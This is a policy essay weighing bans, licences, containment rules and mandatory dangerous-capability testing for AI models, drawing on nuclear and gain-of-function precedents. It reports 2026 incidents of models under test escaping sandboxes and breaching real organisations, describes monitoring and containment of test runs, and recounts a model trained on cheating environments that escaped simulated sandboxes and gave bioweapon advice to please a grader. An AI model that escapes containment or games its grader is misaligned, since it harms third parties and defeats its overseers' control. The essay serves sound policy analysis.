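# Restricting tests as a way to govern dangerous AI capabilities

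## What AI testing is and where a restriction could apply

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something seriously harmful, such as break into computer systems or help someone make a biological weapon. AI companies run most of these tests on their own models, while government institutes and specialist firms run others. Companies use the results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections. Governments have mostly encouraged this. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the European think tank CFG, describes a first wave of AI policy, including the European Union's AI Act, that uses capability tests and red-teaming to try to catch dangerous products before they spread. In red-teaming, people or programs play the attacker and try to make a model misbehave.

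A test restriction would ban some tests, require testers to be licensed, or set conditions on how they contain the tests. The precedent is nuclear arms control, in which governments agreed to limit test explosions. The idea is awkward to apply to AI because a developer often learns that a model is dangerous by testing it. Whether a restriction could still be worthwhile depends a good deal on what the tests involve and when in a model's development or use they take place.

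### One model, from training to release

GPT-6 Astra, a language model that OpenAI released in September 2026, is a convenient example because the company documented the weeks before the release in some detail. A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of internal numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights to improve the model's scores. It usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge collection, followed by post-training, which turns it into a usable assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company uses reinforcement learning to teach its models to reason. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives scores, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Inference means running a finished model to produce output, without changing its weights.

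Developers test AI models before training ends, using saved copies known as snapshots or checkpoints. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes tests on several snapshots and a final judgement based partly on the trend across them. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues recommended such tests at regular intervals and argued that sufficiently worrying results should delay a planned training run or pause one already under way.

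Before Astra's release, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had the highest level of hacking ability in the company's risk framework. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, bases this conclusion on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. Some of Astra's training also stopped that summer for another reason. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused certain training runs for two weeks after other models compromised a third party's systems during a test. It held back some larger reinforcement-learning runs for longer and restarted a big one on August 28.

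The next stage is the fuller dangerous-capability evaluation, which compares a model with a threshold that the developer wrote down beforehand. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction alone. OpenAI tested Astra against this threshold with automated benchmarks and longer trials supervised by experts. In one trial, staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, let it run up to 64 helper agents, and offered no ideas of their own. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

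Shevlane and colleagues distinguish these tests from alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model is inclined to cause harm. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, makes the same distinction and notes that a model can have the capability without the inclination, or the reverse. An obedient model, for example, can be dangerous when a malicious user directs it.

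Red-teaming overlaps with capability evaluation when it tests what a model can contribute to an attack. Anthropic, for example, asked specialists in biological and chemical defence to work through weapons scenarios with its model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Other red-teaming tests the safeguards. A contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get past the protections on the public version of the same model, and found no method that worked universally.

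Many people use a new model before the public does. A company can begin internal use, meaning it uses its own model for real work, well before release. For Astra, this work included programming. OpenAI required the model to pass a set of alignment evaluations before internal use and then limited its availability for an initial period. Deployment, when a model becomes available outside the company, followed in September, and a small group of testers got the most advanced cybersecurity functions first. A rule that takes effect only at deployment therefore doesn't cover the earlier tests or internal use.

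Capabilities also change between releases. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a later checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on two simulated network attacks, and the model completed one that no model had solved before. AISI notes that a capability jump like this does not always need a new release.

### What happens in an evaluation

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sorts misuse tests into automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. According to the paper, automated assessments are broad and repeatable but capture little of the back-and-forth of real misuse.

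The capture-the-flag exercise is a common automated format in cybersecurity. The organisers hide a secret string of characters, the flag, inside a practice machine, and anyone who reads it has shown that they broke in. ExploitGym, a public benchmark from researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere, contains 869 such tasks built on real software flaws, including 186 in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. For each task, the model receives the source code of a vulnerable program, an input that triggers the flaw and causes a crash, and a running copy of the program in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model from affecting anything outside it. The model has to use the flaw to take control, and it can read the code, write an attack, run it, see what failed and revise.

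The system generates a new flag, so the model cannot recite it from memory, and stores it outside the area where the model has permission to work. A model that reads the flag must also pass a second check that it used the intended flaw, since models sometimes get in by another route. In Anthropic's runs, which had time limits of two and six hours, another copy of the model under test performed this check.

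Solving an isolated puzzle is quite different from attacking a company. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, but AISI cautions that even these tasks test skills one at a time. The institute therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that resemble real ones. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to stealing data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a set-up with five separate attempts, standard hacking tools, and a limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. The later Mythos Preview checkpoint finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. However, AISI's ranges are small and undefended, and the model starts with a foothold inside, so the result does not directly show how it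 would perform against a guarded network.

Biological tests appear less dangerous. One set consists of 322 written questions about laboratory problems in virology, and answering them doesn't involve handling a virus. Human experts averaged 22.1% and Astra scored 55.8%, but it is uncertain how far a good score translates into success in the laboratory.

Easy tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI retired its older capture-the-flag set because recent models could solve nearly all of it. Evaluators then turn to longer tasks, real software and sometimes live internet access. These tests give better evidence of actual danger, but they also need the most containment.

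### Why testers remove the safeguards

Before offering a model to customers, companies train it to refuse harmful requests and add separate programs, called classifiers, that block suspicious exchanges. An attacker may get around these safeguards or steal the model's weights, so an evaluator who wants to know the worst case has to test the model without the safeguards.

Leaving safeguards on during a test can invalidate the result. Anthropic sells the same weights as Claude Fable 5.1, which is available to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser restrictions and is available only to vetted users. On most of Anthropic's interfaces, when Fable's classifiers flag a hacking request, an older model answers instead. A hacking test of Fable would therefore mostly measure the older model, so Anthropic tested Mythos with the safeguards off. For much of its biological testing, Anthropic used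 a "helpful-only" snapshot, a version without the safeguards.

The way refusals are scored can determine whether a model crosses a warning line. In OpenAI's biology testing, Astra scored 63% on a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, below OpenAI's warning line of 80%. Many of its failures were refusals, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. That figure is an upper bound, since Astra would surely have got some of those questions wrong, but the uncorrected score alone would have been reassuring.

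After removing refusals, testers still have to bring out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools, added computation or further training. This is called elicitation. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as telling the model to break a task into parts, giving it a command line, generating many answers and keeping the best, or having several copies criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such methods improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. Some gains are much smaller. On a benchmark that awards up to 16 points for progress towards a working attack, a prompt telling Mythos 5.1 to keep trying whenever it gave up early raised its average score from 11.80 to 12.61.

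Testers can never be sure they have found everything a model can do. OpenAI's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It also calls for extra training as part of the test when a company plans to release the weights, which is one of several places where testing and training overlap. For a regulator, this means that a model that fails a dangerous task may still be able to do it under better elicitation, and that the version being tested may be more dangerous than anything the company sells.

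### Ban, licence or containment

OpenAI's browser trial is a useful case for comparing restrictions because it produced a working attack on software in public use. A ban would have made the trial illegal, no matter who ran it or how carefully. Legislators would have to define the banned test narrowly enough to keep ordinary security research legal. They would also lose the test's benefits, since OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers so that they could fix them.

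Under a licence, only named testers could run the trial. The closest existing work concerns how much access outside evaluators get, which companies now largely decide for themselves. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access, from use of the model with minimal information about it up to inspection of its inner workings with comprehensive documentation. The paper responds partly to the EU's code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that is. It does not propose licensing, but a licence would need to specify the level of access and who qualifies for it.

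Containment conditions would let anyone run a test if they did so safely enough. Some developers and testers already take such measures voluntarily. ExploitGym's current edition keeps the test environment offline and prevents the model from installing software during a run. After models reached real systems during external tests in 2026, OpenAI (2026) began reviewing how it agrees on isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring, and when a test must stop. AISI described changes to its own security that October. Containment can make tests less realistic, though. AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. A government could also combine approaches by banning a few tests and licensing the rest with containment conditions.

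All of these differ from a rule that requires tests, which obliges a developer to produce evidence rather than limiting how, or whether, anyone may produce it. Shevlane and colleagues suggested, for example, that regulation could set a minimum period for evaluation before deployment. One law could both require a test and restrict it, for instance by demanding a hacking evaluation and forbidding anyone to run it on the open internet. Limits on publication are different again, because they apply after the test has taken place and the attack exists. OpenAI withheld the names of the products that Astra broke into and how the attacks worked, which reduces the chance that someone copies the attacks.

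### The nuclear comparison

Much of the appeal of restricting tests comes from nuclear arms control, where the test was the step that outsiders could observe. A state can design and assemble a nuclear weapon in secret, but a full-scale explosion shakes the ground, and other governments can detect it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It is not in force, but an article in Lawfare urges the major powers to reaffirm their commitments under it. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed AI treaty, lists limits on nuclear testing among its useful precedents. An AI model's abilities are also hidden, sometimes even from its makers, until someone tests them. However, outside detection, which mattered most for bombs, is harder for AI because a test is inference on computers that may be running many other tasks.

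### Where the positions divide

Four questions separate people who would restrict tests from those who would require them or regulate another stage. The first is whether fewer tests would slow the growth of dangerous capabilities or only leave developers and governments ignorant of them. The second is whether a rule can distinguish testing from training. Companies can use similar tasks for both, and a rule that cannot tell them apart may end up regulating all of AI development or none of it. The third is how much damage the tests themselves do and whether better containment would prevent it. The fourth is whether anyone could verify compliance, because a company or state that gives up a test will want to know that its rivals have given it up too.

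## The case for restricting dangerous tests

No government or major international body appears to have proposed an outright ban on dangerous-capability evaluations. Most people who want restrictions want safer tests, and some say explicitly that testing should continue. Anyone arguing for stricter limits has to draw on arguments from nuclear arms control, a long dispute over laboratory viruses, and reactions to incidents in the summer of 2026, when models under test broke into real organisations' computers.

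### Four arguments

Nuclear test bans rest partly on the idea that armed forces hesitate to rely on a weapon they have never tried, so they have less reason to pay for a design they cannot test. By the same logic, an intelligence agency would not rely on a hacking agent with an unknown success rate in an operation, so a ban on realistic trials would make such agents less attractive to build. Some people who favor realistic tests also accept that untested capabilities are uncertain. Security firms want tests with controlled internet access because they think nobody can measure what a model can do without realistic conditions, according to The Next Web's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026).

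The analogy has a weakness, because a failed break-in usually does the attacker little harm and the attacker can try again, whereas a warhead that fails is a disaster for its owner. Companies also sell the same models for ordinary programming, so customers would discover much of what a model can do even if nobody had tested it for hacking. The argument is probably most persuasive for specialised military systems, which have no civilian users and where failure has serious consequences.

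Testing can also create the danger it is meant to measure. In virology, for example, Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands published work in 2012 in which they passed a modified H5N1 bird flu virus repeatedly between ferrets until it could infect them through the air. Fouchier called the result "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research*. The AI counterpart is training a model further to elicit dangerous capabilities.

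Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a comparable experiment, although this one concerned a model's inclinations more than its skills. Researchers collected 80 training environments in which models had cheated or could cheat, and deliberately trained a large model on them. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems, and it gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Another language model simulated all the tools, so the experiment put no real systems at risk, but the dangerous model existed only because researchers had made it.

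Prompting a model or giving it tools doesn't change its weights, so the claim that testing creates the danger fully applies only to tests that involve further training. But prompting and tool use can still produce a set of instructions and software that reliably gets dangerous work out of the model, and anyone who obtains it can reuse it.

The harm to outsiders is easier to demonstrate. A model that escapes during a test is often at its most dangerous because its safeguards are off. Red Sky Alliance's *Are AI Tests, Safety Risks?* quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, who calls switching safeguards off "a very good thing to do in terms of testing" but warns that models that get out "can cause considerable harm". After OpenAI's models breached the AI company Hugging Face in July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) concluded that some of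 the riskiest behaviour can emerge during pre-release testing.

Hacking tests may be especially prone to accidents because, as Anthropic points out, they favour persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times. If each run independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, a series of a thousand runs would have a 63% chance of at least one failure. Biologists have decades of experience with containment and still have accidents. Undark cites a count of more than 2,300 laboratory-acquired infections between 1979 and 2015, whose compilers concluded that modern containment "may reduce risks, but cannot eliminate them completely".

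People outside the laboratory bear part of this risk without having agreed to it. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), made this argument against dangerous virus research in 2025, when he said that a new presidential order would let the public "say 'no, don't take this risk'" (quoted in the libertarian magazine Reason, 2025). An AI developer that tests an unreleased model likewise decides to take a risk on behalf of everyone whose systems the model might reach.

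The remaining argument is that a test can teach other people how to cause harm. Some experts opposed publication of the H5N1 papers because terrorists might use them. Ralph Baric, a virologist who defends much of this research, told Undark that its downside was a published template for making flu spread more easily between ferrets. AI tests can produce similar material. A set of questions about weapons with an answer key can teach readers about weapons, and a successful hacking trial produces a working attack. An attacker can use even a bare score to choose which model to steal or misuse. Secrecy reduces much of this risk, so the argument supports limits on publication and better protection of test materials more than it supports a ban. The case for a ban is stronger when a tester cannot keep the materials safe from theft.

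### Who would restrict what

METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, shares these worries but does not want fewer tests. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), it says that developers should keep evaluating capabilities before release and also take other, more neglected precautions.

The closest thing to a moratorium was Anthropic's own decision, after the incidents of summer 2026, to pause outside hacking evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its internal evaluations. By August 31 it had resumed both under new conditions. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the same practices.

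By default, testers should use a hardened sandbox with no internet access and verify the configuration before each evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that the task has a solution, because an agent given an impossible task will often look for another way to finish it. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of saying there is no connection. In the earlier incidents, Anthropic's models had been told they were offline when they were not, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real. An automated monitor should track the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes beyond the agreed scope.

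This resembles a licence with containment conditions, except that the developer sets terms for the outsiders who are supposed to check its work. A public authority would not have that conflict of interest, but there are few developed proposals for one. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, recommends a market of government-licensed technical auditors who would enforce biosecurity safeguards in the most advanced models. This would license people to enforce safeguards, but it would not forbid everyone else to run dangerous tests.

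Others would leave testers free to act but hold them responsible for the results. LawAI, a legal research institute, called for mandatory incident reporting after the containment failures, and Mackenzie Arnold, who directs its US policy work, argued at a LawAI event that voluntary reports had proven insufficient. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate among lawmakers and lawyers about holding AI companies liable under the main US anti-hacking statute, consumer-protection rules or new legislation. Liability would make careless tests more expensive without burdening careful ones. Toh (2026) of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues more generally in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as public releases.

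A few proposals would end some tests as a side effect. Supporters of a treaty to halt work on superintelligence, for instance, object to the models themselves, but the treaty would also leave no new models of that kind to test.

### The comparison with gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. The controversial kind makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, which is why people compare AI tests to it. Joe Borelli, a former New York politician, makes the comparison in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026) and calls the 2026 incidents AI's version of "lab leaks". He rejects a ban as too extreme and asks for compulsory incident reports, an extension of a presidential order on AI cyber threats to systems that companies use only internally, and possibly some way of pacing development.

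Fouchier's ferret study was one of two that started the regulatory dispute. In the other, Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin combined a mutated H5N1 surface protein with genes from the flu strain that caused the 2009 pandemic. After a few more mutations, the hybrid also spread through the air between ferrets. Both teams had NIH funding, and both wanted to learn whether H5N1 could become a human pandemic virus.

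In October 2014, after some unrelated laboratory accidents, the Obama administration paused federal funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The experiments remained legal, and the pause lasted until 2017, when a framework for reviewing funding decisions replaced it. According to *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape* (Schuerger, Batalis and colleagues, 2023), the framework defined an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" as one whose transmissibility or virulence someone had increased, and excluded viruses already circulating in nature, however dangerous they were.

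A broader policy followed in 2024, combining the review of enhanced pathogens with older rules on "dual-use" research, meaning useful work that someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. It was due to take effect in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. That month President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function work and promised a replacement policy within months. The government missed its deadlines, and in September 2025 Reason reported that no new policy had appeared and that there were signs that the NIH was still funding risky virus research.

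The replacement arrived in July 2026. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes it as the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy itself, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), lists seven outcomes, including making a pathogen more harmful, helping it spread, making it resist vaccines or treatments, and recreating an extinct one. Federal agencies may not fund an experiment that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes. When an experiment only might produce such an outcome, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it.

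The policy also covers work that unexpectedly turns out to meet the definition. Researchers must stop it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report it can lose access to federal life-science money for up to five years. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The suspension that Trump ordered in 2025 continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system is working.

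### Deciding in advance what is dangerous

Under rules of this kind, people must classify an experiment before they know how it will turn out. Schuerger and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined about 7,000 papers and found that this is one of several reasons the field is hard to regulate. Researchers cannot always tell whether a change will make a pathogen stronger or weaker. Experiments that weaken pathogens can lead to vaccines, but they use the same methods as experiments that strengthen pathogens, and the two often appear in the same study. About a quarter of the papers concerned vaccine development.

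Restricting the tools would not solve the problem either. About 21% of the papers relied on serial passage, the method Fouchier used, which moves a pathogen from one host to the next and requires no gene-editing technology. Members of the same project wrote in Think Global Health that subjective criteria made it hard for some scientists to tell whether the rules applied to them. They wanted regulators to focus on the most dangerous pathogens and on animals likely to infect people.

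The 2026 policy replaced lists of pathogens with a general assessment of risk. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), presents this as a simplification, contrasting earlier "complex and subjective policies" with a "single, clear standard". The standard still depends heavily on judgement. An experiment has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", but the policy gives no number for this. Reviewers must also decide what would count as a serious consequence for society. The duty to stop when an experiment does not go as expected is perhaps the better answer to unpredictability, since it doesn't require anyone to predict the outcome correctly at the start.

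An AI rule would run into the same difficulty, because an evaluator who asks a model to find flaws in a browser does not know in advance whether the model will produce a harmless crash or a working attack. A list of forbidden tests would soon be out of date, and a general standard would leave testers unsure which tests are allowed. AI evaluators could adopt the duty to stop more easily, because software can halt a run within seconds of a warning sign, but stopping only helps if the warning comes before the damage.

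### What the rules on viruses achieved

Scientists disagree about whether the gain-of-function experiments were worth doing, which makes it hard to agree on what the rules achieved. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, told Undark that the H5N1 studies had not produced information useful for countermeasures in humans, and that mutations selected in a laboratory may not be the ones that arise in nature. If he is right, a pause loses little. Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, thinks the studies were useful. Fouchier and Kawaoka found different mutations in the same surface protein, and Sutton says that researchers now check new H5N1 viruses for changes in that protein and prioritize the worrying ones for vaccine development.

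The drawbacks of restrictions are fairly well documented, at least by the researchers affected. The 2014 pause held up projects at many laboratories. Felicia Goodrum, a virologist in Arizona, described colleagues who had to stop work for up to six months during a risk review, a long delay for a doctoral student. Baric fears that restrictions will push research into countries with looser rules. The American Society for Microbiology has warned that the 2026 policy could weaken the response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. Infectious-disease and biosafety experts raise a similar concern in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

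The benefits are harder to measure, because nobody can count the pandemics that a funding rule averted. An NIH spokesperson told Undark in 2024 that the agency was funding no studies of enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. That could mean the rules had worked, but Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, says there have been "very, very few examples" of such studies, which would leave the rules little to prevent.

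The rules also left large gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. The main exception covers the possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins. Beyond that, federal policy mostly does not apply to privately funded research. The 2026 policy strongly encourages privately funded institutions to follow its procedures, but according to a footnote, stopping all such research would require new legislation.

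### How far the comparison carries over to AI

This gap matters for AI because private companies pay for most of the relevant testing. The US government could restrict virus research by withholding the grants virologists depend on. It has no equivalent leverage over OpenAI or Anthropic, so a comparable restriction would need a statute, or government contracts that the companies want enough to accept the restriction as a condition.

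The 2026 policy also does not cover AI models themselves. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House chose to set up a group to monitor developments in AI for biology. The policy exempts purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern takes part. If someone then proposes to make the agent in a laboratory, the policy applies. Testing whether a model can design a more transmissible virus would therefore remain legal, but building the virus with a federal grant would not. The government drew the line between designing an organism and making it, but hacking has no such line because designing an attack produces the attack itself.

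The most important difference is what happens if nobody runs the test. Fouchier's experiment created a virus that would not otherwise have existed, unless nature had produced it. A model has whatever hacking skill it acquired in training even if nobody evaluates it, and its developer may release it without knowing about that skill. Gain-of-function research is therefore a good comparison for tests that train a model to be more dangerous, but a poor one for tests that only measure what a finished model can do.

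Some virologists, including Angela Rasmussen, think the comparison favours tighter rules on AI companies. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (2026), she retells the year's AI incidents as if viruses had leaked from competing laboratories, and has an imagined member of the public ask why nobody regulates the people responsible. She contrasts this with her own profession, which answers to institutions as well as local and federal authorities. The contrast is partly fair, but the gaps in federal law mean that virology is not quite as strictly controlled as she suggests.

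Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described researchers using the company's Claude models for virus work, including a project to help bird flu spread between mammals. *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) reports that Kristian Andersen of Scripps Research regarded many of the examples as basic research and worried that a company could decide which research was too dangerous and shut it down. Licensing AI tests raises the same issue. If governments don't decide who may run them, developers will, by controlling access to the models.

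### Nuclear knowledge, where the government runs the tests

One kind of AI testing already depends on the government's permission. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data", which only people with the right clearance may access. A company that wants to test whether its model can help design a nuclear weapon therefore cannot freely assemble a list of correct answers, and its own staff may not be allowed to judge what the model writes.

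Anthropic deals with this through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear warheads. According to its 2025 system card for the Claude 4 models, the company does not run nuclear-risk evaluations internally. The NNSA assesses the models and shares only high-level measurements and guidance with Anthropic, which does not publish the results. Anthropic and the NNSA have also built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, so the company can use the government's expertise without receiving the secrets behind it.

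The law restricts information about warheads, so only people inside the government can properly grade a model's answers about them. This gives the government control over testing, though not strictly through a licence, since no statute forbids asking a model about warheads. The arrangement shows that a developer can submit a model to a test it doesn't control and act on a result it sees only in outline. But outsiders can't see the questions or the scores, so they have to trust both the developer and the government.

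The arrangement could extend to other subjects where the government holds secrets needed for a good test, such as classified assessments of how a terrorist group might make a pathogen, or undisclosed weaknesses in military networks. It would be much harder to extend to biology or hacking as a whole. Most virology is in published journals, and anyone with the training can write an exam in it. Hacking benchmarks draw on flaws in public software, and thousands of security professionals need to run similar exercises for defence. Legislators would have to restrict knowledge or activities that are now open to give a government agency the same control over these fields, and much of the burden would fall on ordinary researchers.

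The nuclear tests also avoid the containment problem, because they assess what a model knows and do not need to let it act on a network. Someone who obtained a good bomb design from a model would still need uranium or plutonium, while a computer attack requires no comparable material. For biology, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) has asked the US government to develop tests of AI models with input from the public and private sectors. This would give officials a larger role in testing while still allowing others to do it.

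## The case for requiring tests instead

Supporters of compulsory testing point out that AI testing differs from virus research because cancelling a hacking test does not make a model any less able to hack. Shevlane and colleagues made an early version of this case in a 2023 paper with 21 authors, some of them at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They called evaluation necessary but not sufficient for controlling extreme risks, and wanted governments to include it in the rules on releasing models.

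### The argument from ignorance

A model can become skilled at deception, hacking or weapons design during training without its developers intending it, and researchers can take a long time to notice. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better when a prompt led it to reason step by step. The improvement came from the prompt alone, so anyone with access to the model could have found it first, including someone who wanted to misuse it.

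Developers also need measurements to choose safeguards. Strong protections are expensive, and a classifier that blocks hacking requests will block some legitimate security work, so a company has little reason to apply the strictest protections to every model. Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it is badly aligned. A developer can't apply that rule without knowing the model's abilities. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company judged the model's hacking ability before strengthening its protections against harmful hacking.

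A developer that is not allowed to run the test has to guess how dangerous its model is. If it underestimates the danger, it releases the model with weak protections, and the first people to find out may be criminals, who will not obey a ban on testing. Customers needlessly lose useful functions if the developer overestimates the danger.

This conclusion holds only if the model is released. A legislature could forbid the release of any untested model, or demand the strictest safeguards for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Developers would then lose money by not knowing what their models can do, without exposing the public to an unknown risk. But such a law would regulate training or deployment, and adding a ban on testing would do little except stop developers from showing that a model warranted lighter restrictions.

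The argument also doesn't cover tests that train a model to be more dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues said that original research of this kind might need very high security and a demanding risk assessment, so even this early case for testing allowed for restricting some tests.

Few outside evaluators existed in 2023. ARC Evals, which later became METR, had tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release, but hardly any evaluations covered harms on the scale of a war or a pandemic. The leading companies now run such tests routinely, and several governments have adopted rules that rely on them.

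### What the rules require, and when

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on testing but does not prescribe any particular test. Developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, must publish a report on each new model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The largest developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce such risks.

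The law treats release and internal use differently. A company must publish its report before or when it makes the model available to a third party, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). For internal use, the company's framework must cover how it reviews its assessments when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", according to Mondaq's *California enacts SB 53 creating new requirements for developers*. The word "extensively" seems to let a company begin limited internal use before that review.

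The public learns much less about internal use than about released models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 exempted risk assessments of internally used models from publication. Developers instead send summaries to the state's emergency services office, which keeps them confidential. The amendments also reduced the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides little beyond transparency. The law does make developers' own commitments legally binding, but a company that promises few tests has to run only those few.

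New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and are broadly similar. In *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the trade publication The Paypers describes duties to publish a safety framework and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. As in California, the timing of tests depends mainly on the developer's own framework. Illinois also requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits are not tied to model releases, so one could come months after a company starts to use or sell a model.

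The European Union imposes the most direct legal duty to test. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. Companies can show that they comply by following the accompanying code of practice, which calls for lighter evaluations at set points during development and a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. The main deadline is therefore still release, and lawyers disagree about how far the Act's research exemption covers work done before then.

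The United States has no federal equivalent, and members of Congress have changed their proposals several times. In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft bill that would require large developers to issue safety reports before deployment. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* adds that a federal centre for AI standards would license outside organisations to audit the developers. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the draft would also have barred states from requiring tests before release but left them free to regulate how people use AI.

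By July the text had become the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Under its definition, protection is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The definition applies to models "made available or used" in commerce, and the word "used" could cover a company's internal work. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, compares a later revision of this bill with two rivals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could presumably see a model well before customers do. The revised FRONTIER Act contains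 no binding federal safety standards.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has proposed the broadest requirement. Its *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before dangerous systems "are used or deployed" and would ban the most dangerous ones outright. On a plain reading, this covers internal use. Legislators would have to exempt the test itself, because testing a model means running it. They would probably also need tests to decide which systems to ban.

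Most rules now in force set their firmest deadline at release, which leaves a gap when a company uses a model internally first. Shevlane and colleagues noticed this gap in 2023 and suggested that a company might need to evaluate a model before giving it to its own programmers. A model that writes code for AI researchers could insert subtle weaknesses into that code long before any customer uses the model.

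### Decisions that changed after a test

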